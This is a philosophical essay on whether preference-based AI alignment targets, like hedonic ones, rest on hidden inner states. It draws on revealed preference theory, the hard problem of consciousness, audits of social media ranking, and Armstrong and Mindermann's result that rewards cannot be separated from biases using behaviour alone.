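# Do preference-based alignment targets also depend on unobservable inner states?

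## The claim that preferences can be read from behaviour

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the right aims. It involves both the technical work of training a system to pursue a given aim reliably and the choice of that aim, or alignment target, which is whatever the designers want the system to promote or respect. Two candidate targets come from a long debate in philosophy and economics about what makes a life go well. A preference target consists of what people prefer, want or would want. A hedonic target consists of how good or bad people's experiences feel, which is called their valence. A common practical argument for preference targets is that people's wants show in what they do, while their pleasure and pain are hidden in consciousness, so a machine can learn about wants far more easily.

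Suppose Ana asks a household assistant to wake her at six so she can go running. At six she is asleep, and on each of the last three mornings she switched off her alarm and slept on. An assistant with a preference target has to infer what Ana wants from her request, the alarm record and anything she said afterwards. An assistant with a hedonic target has to predict how the day will feel to her with and without being woken. The answers can differ, since Ana may want to train for a race even though every early run is miserable. In both cases the right action depends on a hidden variable, a quantity that matters to the target but is not in the data.

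### The case for behaviour

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the preference target its best-known formulation in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He restates its three principles in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour".

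Russell makes the idea precise with what he calls an assistance game. A human and a robot act together, and both are trying to maximise the same payoff, but in the basic version only the human knows what the payoff is. The robot begins with a probability for each set of preferences the human might have and revises those probabilities as it watches. If θ stands for a possible set of preferences and b for the observed behaviour, the revision follows Bayes' rule:

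P(θ | b) ∝ P(b | θ) × P(θ)

Suppose the assistant starts with even odds that Ana wants the run on balance or would rather sleep. Suppose also that people who want the run switch off the alarm one morning in four, and people who would rather sleep do so three mornings in four. Each time Ana switches off the alarm, the odds that she would rather sleep triple, so after three times they are 27 to 1. The assistant has learned something about what Ana wants without observing her inner states.

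*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) discusses several possible alignment targets, including revealed preferences, which an observer ascribes to a person based only on their choices. Gabriel sees it as an advantage that this approach "works with data that is accessible to the agent" and that economists have studied it thoroughly, but he rejects revealed preferences as a sufficient target.

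The claim that preferences can be read from behaviour is better put as a claim about what a preference is. It doesn't require preferences to be visible. Russell's robot starts out not knowing the payoff and has to infer it, so the payoff is already a hidden variable. On this view, if Ana wants to go for a run, her wanting is, at least in large part, a disposition to get up for it, plan around it and be annoyed at missing it. Evidence about her behaviour is then evidence about the preference itself, and enough of it ought to settle what she prefers. A feeling seems different, because someone could know everything Ana does, and perhaps everything her brain does, and still wonder what the morning is like for her. This version of the claim deserves a serious test because it offers a reason why a target based on preferences should be easier than one based on feelings, in principle as well as in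 practice.

### From measuring pleasure to recording choices

The summary *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?* notes that Russell uses "preferences" in the economist's sense. Economists went through a version of this argument long before AI existed. In their early theory of consumer choice, "utility" meant pleasure, and consumers sought as much of it as possible.

According to Colander (2007), in *Edgeworth's Hedonimeter and the Quest to Measure Utility*, Francis Edgeworth, one of the founders of mathematical economics, believed that utility was directly measurable and hoped that new developments in "physio-psychology" would make it possible to measure it. *Edgeworth’s exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) reconstructs his wider plan for an exact utilitarian science based on evolutionary biology and psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli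 relate to the strength of sensations.

In 1881 Edgeworth imagined an ideal instrument, the hedonimeter, that would register a person's pleasure from moment to moment and draw it as a curve. If v(t) is the height of the curve at time t, the happiness between two moments is the area under it:

H = ∫ v(t) dt

Adding up the areas for all sentient beings gives the total that a utilitarian wants to maximise. Edgeworth's unit for the instrument was the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice. He took it as an axiom that all such increases are equal in value, whoever has them, and conceded that he could not prove it. Even a perfect hedonimeter would have depended on this axiom, and its readings could not have confirmed it.

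Later economists gave up the project. In *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory*, D. Wade Hands (2007) attributes this largely to a change in what scientists accepted as observation. Nineteenth-century empiricists such as John Stuart Mill had accepted introspection, but by the early twentieth century it no longer counted, and a theory built on inner feelings looked unscientific. Economists replaced amounts of pleasure with rankings, which show that Ana prefers the run to the sofa but not by how much.

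Lionel Robbins (1932) gave a much-cited reason for being content with rankings. If two observers disagree about whether a man prefers one thing to another, they can ask him, or offer him the choice and watch. Neither method can settle whether he gets more satisfaction from his income than a neighbour gets from hers. Robbins thought physiology would not help either, because examining their blood would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction".

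This passage supports preference targets less than it first seems to. Robbins distinguishes one person's ordering from a comparison of magnitudes across people, and preferences can be involved in both. He says that ranking one person's preference above another's in importance is a value judgement with no place in pure science. If Ana's alarm also wakes her partner, who wants to sleep, an assistant that aims at preferences has to weigh their preferences against each other, so Robbins's argument applies to it as much as to a hedonimeter.

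In 1938, Paul Samuelson moved economics further away from claims about the mind. He observed that economists had stopped claiming to know by introspection how utility behaves, and that many would say they could not know by introspection how people rank things either. His alternative became known as revealed preference theory. Its core is a consistency condition. As Hands explains in *The Road to Rationalization*, a person who chooses A when B is available will choose B only when A is not available. An economist can check this against records of purchases. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, Samuelson wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left the consumer better off.

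Hands quotes a standard 1995 graduate textbook that recommends the choice-based approach because it makes assumptions about choices, which are directly observable, rather than about preferences, which "are not". Economics, the discipline that did most to replace feelings with preferences, thus came to class preferences as unobservable too. Hands adds that economists did not agree at any of these stages on what the theory's observable content was, although each change was supposed to improve it.

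### Valence realism and the hard problem

Some people have returned to something like Edgeworth's hope. Valence realism is the view that there is a fact about how good or bad an experience feels. Closer To Truth's *QRI's State-Space, Qualia Formalism, Valence Realism* attributes it to the Qualia Research Institute, a non-profit that studies consciousness, and describes it as the thesis that valence is a real and well-defined property of conscious states. The institute also holds that mathematics can represent the structure of experience precisely. Valence realism does not require this, because Ana's headache may in fact be worse than her boredom even if no formula describes either. It also leaves open whether valence is the only thing worth promoting.

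In the blog post excerpted in *How understanding valence could help make future AIs*, Mike Johnson, a co-founder of the institute, argues that valence would be useful to AI designers. If pleasure is a core part of what people value, he reasons, an exact definition of it would make it easier to choose what an AI should maximise and to build that aim in. If pleasure is not a core value, designers could still use the definition as a check, by asking a system how much pleasure a plan would destroy and treating a large loss as a warning. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Reflective Processes* similarly suggests that valence might provide "computer-legible targets" for alignment, which researchers would look for by mapping experiences against brain activity and people's own reports.

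The usual objection is that this makes alignment wait for a solution to the hard problem of consciousness, the problem of explaining why physical processes come with experience at all. The philosopher David Chalmers named it in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995) and contrasted it with the "easy" problems, such as explaining how a system tells stimuli apart, reports on its internal states, directs its attention and deliberately controls its behaviour. These are easy only in a relative sense, and Chalmers expects the details to take a century or two. But scientists know what a solution would look like, because each problem concerns something the system does and is solved by finding the mechanism that does it.

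Chalmers argues that experience does not fit this pattern. Being a gene amounts to storing and transmitting hereditary information, so once a biologist has shown how DNA does this, it makes no sense to ask why DNA is also a gene. But a neuroscientist who has explained how the brain discriminates, integrates and reports information can still sensibly ask why any of this is felt. Chalmers raises the same question about a proposal by Francis Crick and Christof Koch that links consciousness to neural oscillations of 35 to 75 hertz. The oscillations might explain how the brain binds colour and shape into one object, but they would not explain why experience accompanies binding. Philosophers who think that experience consists in such functions deny that anything is left unexplained, and the dispute is still open.

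The claim about preferences looks stronger in light of this contrast. If wanting is a matter of what a person is disposed to do, explaining it is one of the easy problems, like explaining the control of behaviour, while valence is part of the hard problem. Johnson's view of happiness separates wanting from valence further. He thinks that happiness, unlike goals, probably depends on low-level details of how a system is built, so two systems that behave alike might feel quite different.

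This reasoning has two weak points. First, a function can be "easy" in Chalmers's sense and still be impossible to infer from behaviour, because "easy" means that some mechanism would explain it, and several mechanisms may produce the same behaviour. Second, an AI with a hedonic target needs a linking law, a principle that specifies which physical or functional states go with which feelings. It does not need to know why brain processes give rise to feelings, just as people could use aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked. As usually stated, the objection therefore overstates what the target requires, though it is harder to say whether anyone could confirm a linking law while the hard problem remains unsolved.

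### Identifiability and the three kinds of access

Neither target is directly observable, so a fair comparison needs a more exact concept. Statisticians call a hidden variable identifiable when the data, given stated assumptions, determine its value uniquely. If two different values would produce exactly the same data, the variable is not identifiable, and collecting more of the same kind of data will not help.

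In Ana's case, the odds of 27 to 1 came from assuming that people who want the run silence the alarm less often than people who would rather sleep. Suppose instead that grogginess makes everyone silence it three mornings in four, whatever they want. What Ana does each morning is then equally likely either way, so the odds are still even after a thousand mornings. The alarm record is the same in both calculations, so the difference in odds comes entirely from the assumption about how wants lead to behaviour.

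Machine-learning researchers usually represent what a person wants as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Gabriel cites Andrew Ng and Russell's finding that many reward functions fit any observed behaviour, a problem they called degeneracy. In the extreme case, a function that assigns zero to everything fits any behaviour, because it rates every action equally. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, describe the human reward function as unobservable and say that any method for approximating it from human feedback has to assume a model of human preferences, whether or not its designers state that model.

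What an observer can identify also depends on the kind of access they have. The first kind is watching what people do and say in the situations they happen to be in. Gabriel points out that this gives little information about rare situations such as emergencies, where a mistake may do the most harm.

Experiments and questions are a second kind of access, and they can distinguish between hypotheses that observation alone cannot. Suppose Ana ranks running above reading and reading above ironing. The scores 3, 2, 1 and the scores 300, 2, 1 predict the same choice from any selection of the three. If we then offer her either reading for certain or a coin toss between running and ironing, the first set of scores makes both offers worth 2, while the second makes the coin toss worth 150.5, so she should take it. The experiment separates the two hypotheses, provided that Ana chooses by expected value.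 Unlimited access of this kind would yield what Stuart Armstrong's post *Learning human preferences* calls black-box knowledge, a full map from every circumstance to what the person would do in it.

The third kind is full knowledge of how the brain works, which Armstrong's post treats as white-box access. He distinguishes it from a richer, structured kind, in which the observer also knows which parts of the mechanism are beliefs, which are preferences and which select actions. A complete wiring diagram does not include those labels, or labels for pleasure and pain. The two targets have this in common, though the contrast between easy and hard problems tends to hide it.

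The depth of a hidden-variable problem, then, depends partly on how much an observer could learn about the person without resolving it. The problem is shallow if Ana can clear up a doubt by answering a question, deeper if the doubt would outlast every possible experiment, and deeper still if it would remain for an observer who understood her whole brain. The depth also depends on what kind of assumption would resolve the remaining doubt. Some assumptions are factual and could be checked by a later study, such as how often sleepy people silence alarms they want to obey. Others are normative assumptions about what a person really wants or what counts as an error, which observation cannot supply. If Ana's evening self and morning self disagree, for example, someone has to decide which of them the assistant should obey. A law linking brain states to feelings is a third kind of assumption. If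 valence realism is right, it concerns a matter of fact, but no outside observer can check it directly.

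## Choosing which kind of preference to aim at

Philosophers of economics give two main accounts of what a preference is, and what an observer has to assume about Ana depends on which is right. Behaviourists hold that a preference is a pattern in what a person chooses, or would choose given the chance, while mentalists hold that it is a mental state that ranks options and helps to cause choices. If Ana silences her alarm every morning and always would, a behaviourist concludes that she prefers to sleep, because on this view the preference is just that pattern. A mentalist allows that she may prefer the run and keep failing to act on it.

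Ordinary speech supports both answers. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, discusses an example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, in which Jill drinks water with dinner because she has promised her husband to stay sober. We can naturally say either that Jill preferred wine but kept her promise or that, given the promise, she preferred water. Fanciullo calls a preference behavioural if it reflects everything that disposes Jill to act, and genuine if it reflects only what actually attracts or repels her. A waiter would see the same order whatever her reason for choosing water. But a household assistant buying drinks for another dinner, after the promise has lapsed, can rely on that order only if it knows her reason.

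### Choices or states of mind

The best-known modern defence of behaviourism in economics is *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. They argue that economists want to explain and predict choices, so their theories are only about choices. Brain scans showing that shoppers do not weigh costs and benefits cannot refute such a theory, because it does not describe how shoppers decide. On their view, when an economist says that a policy makes someone better off, this means only that the person would choose it, and it is not the economist's job to improve what people want, as a therapist might.

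Amartya Sen had already attacked this view in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). He argued that people expect choices to obey Samuelson's consistency condition because they assume that choices express an underlying ranking. Without that assumption, reversing a choice from one day to the next would not seem odd. In Sen's view, revealed preference theory therefore relies on the mental states it was supposed to replace. He also pointed out that people who follow a social norm may act as if they cared about others more than they do, so an observer who inferred their preferences directly from their behaviour would be wrong about them.

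A later example of Sen's, from 1993, shows how hard it is to identify preferences from choices without referring to the chooser's mind. A guest takes nothing from the fruit bowl when one apple is left, but takes an apple when there are two. These choices are inconsistent if the options are described only as an apple or nothing. They become consistent if the option the guest declined is described as "taking the last apple", but an observer can describe it that way only by knowing what the guest thinks matters.

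In *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021), the philosopher Johanna Thoma accepts part of this criticism. She agrees that behaviourists need some facts about the mind to describe the options a person is choosing between. But she argues that the preference itself can still be a pattern of choices among options described this way. Economists can then keep their usual methods and stay neutral about most of the psychology.

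Mentalists think this concedes too little. Hausman argues in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) that a preference is a person's comparative evaluation of alternatives and leads to a choice only in combination with beliefs, so the same choice can come from different preferences. Franz Dietrich and Christian List argue in *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics* (2016) that behaviourists confuse the evidence for a theory with its subject matter. Physicists accept particles that nobody can see because their best theories need them, and Dietrich and List think economists may accept preferences and beliefs on the same grounds. They add that mental states in this sense need not be identical to brain states, so a mentalist does not have to turn economics into neuroscience.

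A behaviourist can reply that we should posit a mental state only if doing so improves predictions. This is a good reply when prediction is the only goal. A restaurant deciding how much wine to buy can ignore whether Jill was longing for a glass. But an AI system with a preference target also has to decide what to do for Jill, and correctly predicting that she will order water doesn't settle that. Gul and Pesendorfer's account of welfare covers this case by defining "better for Jill" as "what Jill would choose". Designers who adopt that definition still need a reason to think that an AI system should promote welfare in that sense.

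Fanciullo suggests that the main attraction of the behaviourist account of welfare may be that it makes welfare measurable. He also notes that a person can rationally prefer to suffer a harm in someone else's place, and that satisfying this preference does not make the person better off. This is an objection to using preferences to measure welfare, but a weaker one to using them as a target for AI, since designers might want a system to respect such a preference even though satisfying it is bad for the person.

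### The smart pantry

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) uses a thought experiment to show what can go wrong when a system treats choices as preferences. A "smart" pantry observes what its owner eats and orders more of it. The maker earns nothing when the owner eats more, and only wants the owner to be pleased enough to buy another pantry or recommend it. The pantry works well in many ways. The milk never runs out, and the owner discovers new foods.

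The owner also has a weakness for Doritos and finishes any bag within reach. Before the pantry arrived, the owner kept only a few small bags in the house to limit this. The pantry gradually replaces them with large bags, then orders more large bags, and the owner eats them all. The pantry predicts very accurately what the owner will eat, but the owner is eating far more Doritos than they want to and is no longer sure the pantry is worth having.

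Kleinberg et al. use the case to distinguish prediction problems, where the aim is to forecast behaviour, from what they call inversion problems, where the aim is to infer an unrecorded mental state from the behaviour it helped produce. They compare inversion to sonar. A submarine's instruments record only how long a sound takes to return, and the crew can convert that time into a distance because physicists know how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water. To infer preferences from eating, the pantry would need a similar account of how preferences lead to eating, including the effect of having a bag within reach.

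More data of the same kind cannot replace that account. Records of another thousand snacks would improve the forecast of the next one, but they wouldn't show whether the Doritos were a treat or a temptation, because the owner would eat them in the same way in either case. Engineers usually test an algorithm by checking its predictions against behaviour they have held back. The pantry would pass that test despite the problem, because the held-back data also records only what the owner ate.

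The same trouble arises when engineers automate expert judgement. Kleinberg et al. cite research suggesting that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. An algorithm that learns to predict their diagnoses will also learn the ones they make when tired, and the authors know of none that corrects for fatigue. The pantry has no equivalent of the later tests that can sometimes show whether an X-ray diagnosis was right, although the authors note that even a biopsy result is often another expert's judgement.

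They do propose partial remedies. Designers could compare quick behaviour, such as clicking, with slower behaviour, such as writing a comment, and be more cautious where the two diverge. They could also survey a small group of people about what they want, learn how the answers relate to behaviour, and apply the result to everyone else. Both methods need a psychological model as well as data. If even the slowest behaviour on record is somewhat automatic, designers can estimate fully deliberate behaviour only with a model. The authors say in a note that by "preferences" they mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, and that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, "whatever that may even mean".

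Behaviourists have a reply to the pantry, and Gul and Pesendorfer themselves supplied the mathematics for it in *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001). They looked at choices between menus, meaning the sets of options from which a person will choose later. In their model each option x has a value u(x), which guides the person when committing in advance, and a pull v(x), which tempts the person when the option is at hand. A menu A is worth

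U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y range over the options in A. The second term makes the person pay for whatever tempts them most, whether or not they give in to it.

Suppose u is 3 and v is 0 for a small bag, and u is 1 and v is 4 for a large bag. A cupboard with only small bags is worth 3. If the cupboard has both, the owner chooses the large bag, because 1 + 4 is more than 3 + 0, and the cupboard is worth 5 − 4 = 1. So the owner will buy only small bags, although they would eat from a large one if it were there. An observer who had seen both the shopping and the eating could work this out from choices alone.

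This answers the charge that behaviourists cannot make sense of self-control. The pantry went wrong partly because it used too few of its owner's choices, and it made matters worse by taking over the shopping, so the owner stopped making the most useful ones. But the reply also assumes that the owner's choices at the shop should decide what belongs in the cupboard. Someone could object that the owner is anxious about their weight when shopping and knows better what they enjoy when on the sofa. What the owner buys and eats is consistent with both views.

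### What two audits of social media found

In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) looked for the gap from the hypothetical pantry example in two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks posts from a user's friends and learns from quick reactions made while scrolling. People You May Know suggests new friends and learns from more careful decisions. If people favour their own group more when they act quickly than they would on reflection, News Feed should show more of this bias than People You May Know.

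The researchers put the idea into a simple model. Let u be how much a user values a post, let g be 1 if the author belongs to another group and 0 otherwise, and let b be the strength of the bias, which is greater when people act fast. The probability of a click is then

P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u(1 − bg)))

Suppose two users see a post by a friend from another group. The first values it at 2 but has a bias of 0.5 when scrolling, while the second values it at 1 and has no bias. For both, u(1 − bg) equals 1, so both click 73% of the time, and we can't distinguish them however many clicks we observe. If they slowed down and the first user's bias disappeared, that user would click 88% of the time and the second would still click 73%. Observing them in a slower setting can therefore distinguish them, provided slowing down removes the bias without changing how much they value the post.

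In the audit, American users reported how much they wanted to see each post, and the team compared their answers with Facebook's ranking. Posts that users wanted more tended to rank higher. But among posts that users wanted equally, the algorithm ranked those by friends of another race lower. On average, posts by friends of the user's own race in the least-wanted quarter ranked nearly as high as posts by friends of another race in the next quarter up. The team detected no bias in the friend suggestions. The results followed the same pattern in India, where the team compared Hindus and Muslims.

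The comparison between the two algorithms is only suggestive, because they differ in other ways and outsiders cannot inspect them. A laboratory experiment by the same team gives better evidence about the effect of haste. Participants chose among films recommended by strangers, whose names the researchers assigned at random to signal the strangers' group. Participants favoured their own group more strongly when rushed, and an algorithm trained on the rushed choices was more biased than one trained on unhurried choices.

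Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, ran a similar audit of Twitter, now X, in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the platform's algorithm would have shown each user and, for comparison, the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. At the time, the algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, for example by replying or by lingering for two minutes. Participants rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

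The tweets that the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the latest ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24. They also left users feeling worse about the other side, by 0.17. Some people may like angry tweets, so these figures alone do not show that the algorithm's choices went against users' preferences. Experiments at Twitter had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based ranking, so by that measure they prefer it. But when surveyed, users did not prefer the political tweets it had chosen for them.

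Both audits use people's answers as the standard for judging their clicks. A behaviourist can fairly object that answering a survey is also behaviour, and that people may give the answer that makes them look good. Agan and colleagues reply that their participants did not know the study was about discrimination, and that a wish to look good should have affected answers about new friends too. This makes it less likely that people were answering to look good, but it does not show that their answers reveal what they really want. The team says it calls slow decisions "preferences" for convenience, because there is no definitive way to know someone's true preferences.

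Platforms also cannot simply switch from clicks to users' answers. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues point out in *Human bias in algorithm design* that people often cannot explain their preferences. They know that the nachos look better than the salad, but often don't know how they reached that judgment. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by users' answers, the result was less angry and less partisan, but may also have favoured tweets that users already agreed with.

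The audits do show that scrolling and answering questions point to different preferences in the same people. Morewedge and colleagues describe a similar split among Netflix users, who tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow shows. They also cite an experiment in which researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Afterwards, the users spent 22% less time on Facebook than before and reported higher well-being, which suggests that some of their earlier use was habit. The researchers based that conclusion partly on how people said they felt.

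### What developers aim at now

Ranking by engagement treats what people click as what they want. Developers of AI assistants have more evidence of what users want, because users tell an assistant what to do. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company rewrote it in October 2026 and made "faithfulness to human intent" its foundation.

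OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains why models should go beyond literal obedience. They need to understand people's intentions and values to exercise good judgement in situations that their instructions do not cover. Under the new Spec, a person's instructions are usually the clearest signal of what they value, but not the only one. A new subsection explains how past conversations and memories should inform a model's view of what someone intends and prefers. Users can ask a model to argue for one side, but it should not assume that they want this merely because it expects them to like the answer.

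Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI on the gap between behaviour and preference. A model that follows instructions only literally, or aims for immediate approval, fails in cases its users did not foresee. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgement with its own. OpenAI instead wants the model to raise considerations that might change the person's mind, such as the chance of regretting an angry email, and then leave the decision to them. The model should not treat its forecast of their eventual decision as one they have already made.

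On this approach, Ana's request for a six o'clock call outweighs her alarm record. The evening before, the assistant could mention the three mornings when she slept on and ask whether she still wants the call, but it should not conclude on its own that she would rather sleep. It is less clear what the assistant should do at six, when Ana mumbles that she wants to be left alone, contradicting her earlier request. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the Spec is that many of its new examples have obvious answers and do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

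The Spec is therefore mentalist about what matters, since it directs models towards intentions and values and uses behaviour as evidence of them. The high rank it gives to instructions could be justified by the factual claim that they usually show what people value better than other evidence does, or by respect for the people who give them. In an earlier explanation of its approach, OpenAI says it wants models to follow instructions from the company, developers and users rather than pursue the good of humanity on their own, because it values human autonomy and does not want to settle moral questions for everyone. Someone persuaded by this might want an assistant to follow an instruction even when other evidence is a better guide to the values of the person who gave it.

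Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that the company admits its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. There are also signs that people's use of chatbots can differ from what they endorse, as their use of social media does. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues analysed 140,000 prompts from the chat histories of 52 volunteers to find cases where people handed over personal judgements, such as whether to leave a job. The volunteers were often unaware that they did this, and were dissatisfied when they saw the results. The group is small, and being shown their habits as a form of reliance may itself have caused some of the dissatisfaction. Still, each of those prompts was an explicit request, so a system that only counted requests would have treated them as evidence that people wanted more of the same.

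### Observability and authority

Designers who want to align an AI system with people's preferences seem to face a dilemma. They can observe patterns in what people choose, but it is doubtful that the system should promote whatever people tend to choose. People's considered wishes have a better claim to guide the system, but nobody observes them directly.

The dilemma overstates how observable choice patterns are. A behaviourist preference includes what a person would choose in situations that never arise, which an observer can only estimate or find out by experiment. Choices also vary with details that seem irrelevant. In an example from Morewedge and colleagues, people may save more for retirement if the money comes out of future pay rises than if it comes out of their present income. An algorithm that learned from the first scheme would infer that people want to save a lot, and one that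 learned from the second would infer that they want to save little. Even someone who knew what each worker would do under every possible scheme would still have to decide which scheme reveals the worker's preference.

Authority may also sometimes come from an observable act rather than a hidden state. When a competent adult refuses an operation, doctors respect the refusal because the patient made it, without first checking that it reflects the patient's deepest values. If instructions to an AI system have the same kind of authority, the dilemma does not arise when the system is following them.

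This is the best option for a behaviourist, but most of the behaviour that algorithms learn from is not a decision of this sort. The pantry's owner never asked for large bags, and a user who lingers on an infuriating tweet has not asked for more of them. Even a clear request doesn't cover every situation. If Ana asks for a call at six and there is a thunderstorm at half past five, the assistant has to guess what the request was for, which again means inferring a state of mind.

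A mentalist can also work with considered wishes that are hidden, since people routinely infer things they cannot see. Kleinberg et al. expect inversion to remain imperfect and suggest that algorithms work with a range of possible mental states, much as statisticians report a margin of error. A pantry that treated the Doritos as possibly a temptation would already serve its owner better. Some of the uncertainty is about ordinary facts, and researchers can reduce it by asking the owner, in a calm moment a month later, which size of bag they would rather have had.

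But suppose the owner says small bags and still reaches for a large one every evening. The researchers then know what the owner says when calm and does when tempted, and they have to decide which of the two to design the pantry for. Another survey would not settle this. Kleinberg et al. settle it by defining preferences as what people would choose more deliberately, which is a normative assumption, though a widely shared one. Designers who accept it can no longer argue that preferences are easy to learn because wanting is just a disposition to act, since the owner is disposed to eat the Doritos but, by this definition, does not prefer to.

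## Separating what people want from the mistakes they make

To serve its owner well, the smart pantry needed an account of how wants lead to eating, including when the owner eats something they don't want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even a powerful algorithm can't learn both what a person wants and which mistakes they make from behaviour alone, even if it knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

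### Policies, planners and rewards

The proof concerns inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward function from behaviour. Many of these methods assume that people choose the best available action, or that they are "noisily rational", meaning they choose better actions more often but slip at random. But people's mistakes follow patterns. If Ana wants to run but is so groggy every morning that she silences her alarm, a method that models mistakes as random will eventually infer that she wants to sleep.

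To study the problem in general, Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. The reward function R records how much the person wants each action, on a scale from −1 to 1. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, which is a complete list of what the person would do in every situation. All of the person's skill, forgetfulness and bad habits belong to the planner. *What are biases anyway multiple type signatures* accordingly treats a person's bias as the difference between their planner and a perfect one. In symbols,

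p(R) = π

An observer who knows the policy π still has to find the right planner p and reward function R. The first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof is to let p be the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. So even complete knowledge of what Ana would do doesn't rule out any hypothesis about what she wants.

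An observer can narrow down R only by assuming something about p. To learn from Ana's policy, an assistant needs to know how likely the policy is for each thing she might want:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The sum runs over all possible planners, and P(p) is the probability of planner p before the assistant has seen any behaviour. Without P(p), the left-hand side is undefined. The earlier odds of 27 to 1 that Ana would rather sleep depended on such an assumption.

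### Five explanations of one smoker

Suppose Ben accepts a cigarette whenever someone offers him one. Every morning, he also pays a shopkeeper two euros to keep his own packet in a locked drawer. The table gives five explanations of this behaviour, and the numbers are the rewards for each action. All five explanations predict that Ben will do both.

| Explanation | Accept / refuse | Pay / don't pay | How Ben's planner chooses |
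|---|---|---|---|
| He wants to quit but gives in to cravings | −1 / +1 | +1 / −1 | Takes the better option, except when someone offers a cigarette, when it takes the worse one |
| He wants to smoke but gives in to guilt | +1 / −1 | −1 / +1 | Takes the better option, except at the shop, when it takes the worse one |
| He wants to do exactly what he does | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 | Always takes the better option |
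| He wants the reverse of everything he does | −1 / +1 | −1 / +1 | Always takes the worse option |
| He wants nothing | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Accepts and pays, whatever the rewards are |

The last three explanations need a perfectly competent planner, a perfectly incompetent one and an indifferent one. Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like these degenerate. An observer can construct them for anyone by copying out the person's behaviour, and we learn nothing new about Ben from them.

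The craving and guilt explanations both describe plausible people, and we can turn one into the other by reversing the sign of every reward and swapping the situations where Ben succeeds with those where he fails. The same reversal works for any person. If −p is the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. Nothing Ben does can show which explanation is correct, yet a helpful assistant would keep cigarettes away from him under one and fetch them under the other.

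Asking Ben whether he wants to quit would not show which explanation is right, because his policy already includes his answer. A policy covers every situation, including those in which someone asks him a question, offers him a bet or pays him to stop smoking for a month. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so nothing Ben could do would surprise the observer. If he says that he wants to quit, he may be reporting honestly, he may be speaking out of guilt, or saying so may be one more thing he wants to do. Each explanation in the table can account for his answer with one more column.

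This makes the problem worse than the doubt about Ana's scores, which a coin toss could resolve. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that observing someone who always chooses optimally, in enough different environments, removes such doubts. Observing a person in many environments does not help when the observer also has to find out how well that person chooses.

### What experiments take for granted

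In practice, experiments do seem to separate wants from mistakes. In *Toy model of preference bias and extra information*, Armstrong imagines someone bidding for chocolate in an auction where the best strategy is to bid what the chocolate is worth to you. The bidder values milk chocolate at €40 and dark at €30. Before each sale, the auctioneer mentions either 60 or 0 at random, which raises or lowers the bid by €10. The bidder therefore offers €50 or €30 for milk chocolate and €40 or €20 for dark.

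Armstrong lists six combinations of preferences and biases that produce exactly the same bids. The natural explanation is that the bidder prefers milk chocolate and is subject to anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number influences a person's estimate. The bidder may also be fully rational and get €10 worth of satisfaction from naming a price close to a number they have just heard. Or they may prefer dark chocolate but have a second bias that makes them respond to the auctioneer's wording. The auctioneer describes milk chocolate as "sweet" and dark as "sour", which adds €10 to the bid for milk and takes €10 off the bid for dark.

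Suppose the bidder now chooses which number the auctioneer mentions. Someone who enjoys matching the number should choose 0, because they can then match it at a low price. Someone who suffers from anchoring should choose their own valuation to cancel the effect, or pick at random if they don't know the number affects them. If the bidder picks at random, anchoring looks like the right explanation.

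The experiment does not strictly rule out that the bidder is rational, since we can suppose there is another reward for picking numbers at random when invited to. This seems contrived, and Armstrong agrees that the anchoring explanation is right. He argues that it seems contrived because we already make assumptions about people, such as that they want more money and consider any euro as good as another. These assumptions are true of people, but an AI system cannot learn them from the bids, so someone has to build them in.

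### How badly an AI system could go wrong

Suppose an assistant is looking after Ben at a party and has to decide how many of his twenty cigarettes to give him. If he wants to smoke, each cigarette is worth +1 to him, and if he wants to quit, each is worth −1. Giving him all twenty falls 20 short of the best choice if he wants to quit, and giving him none falls 20 short if he wants to smoke. Giving him ten limits the shortfall to 10 either way, and any other number risks a larger one.

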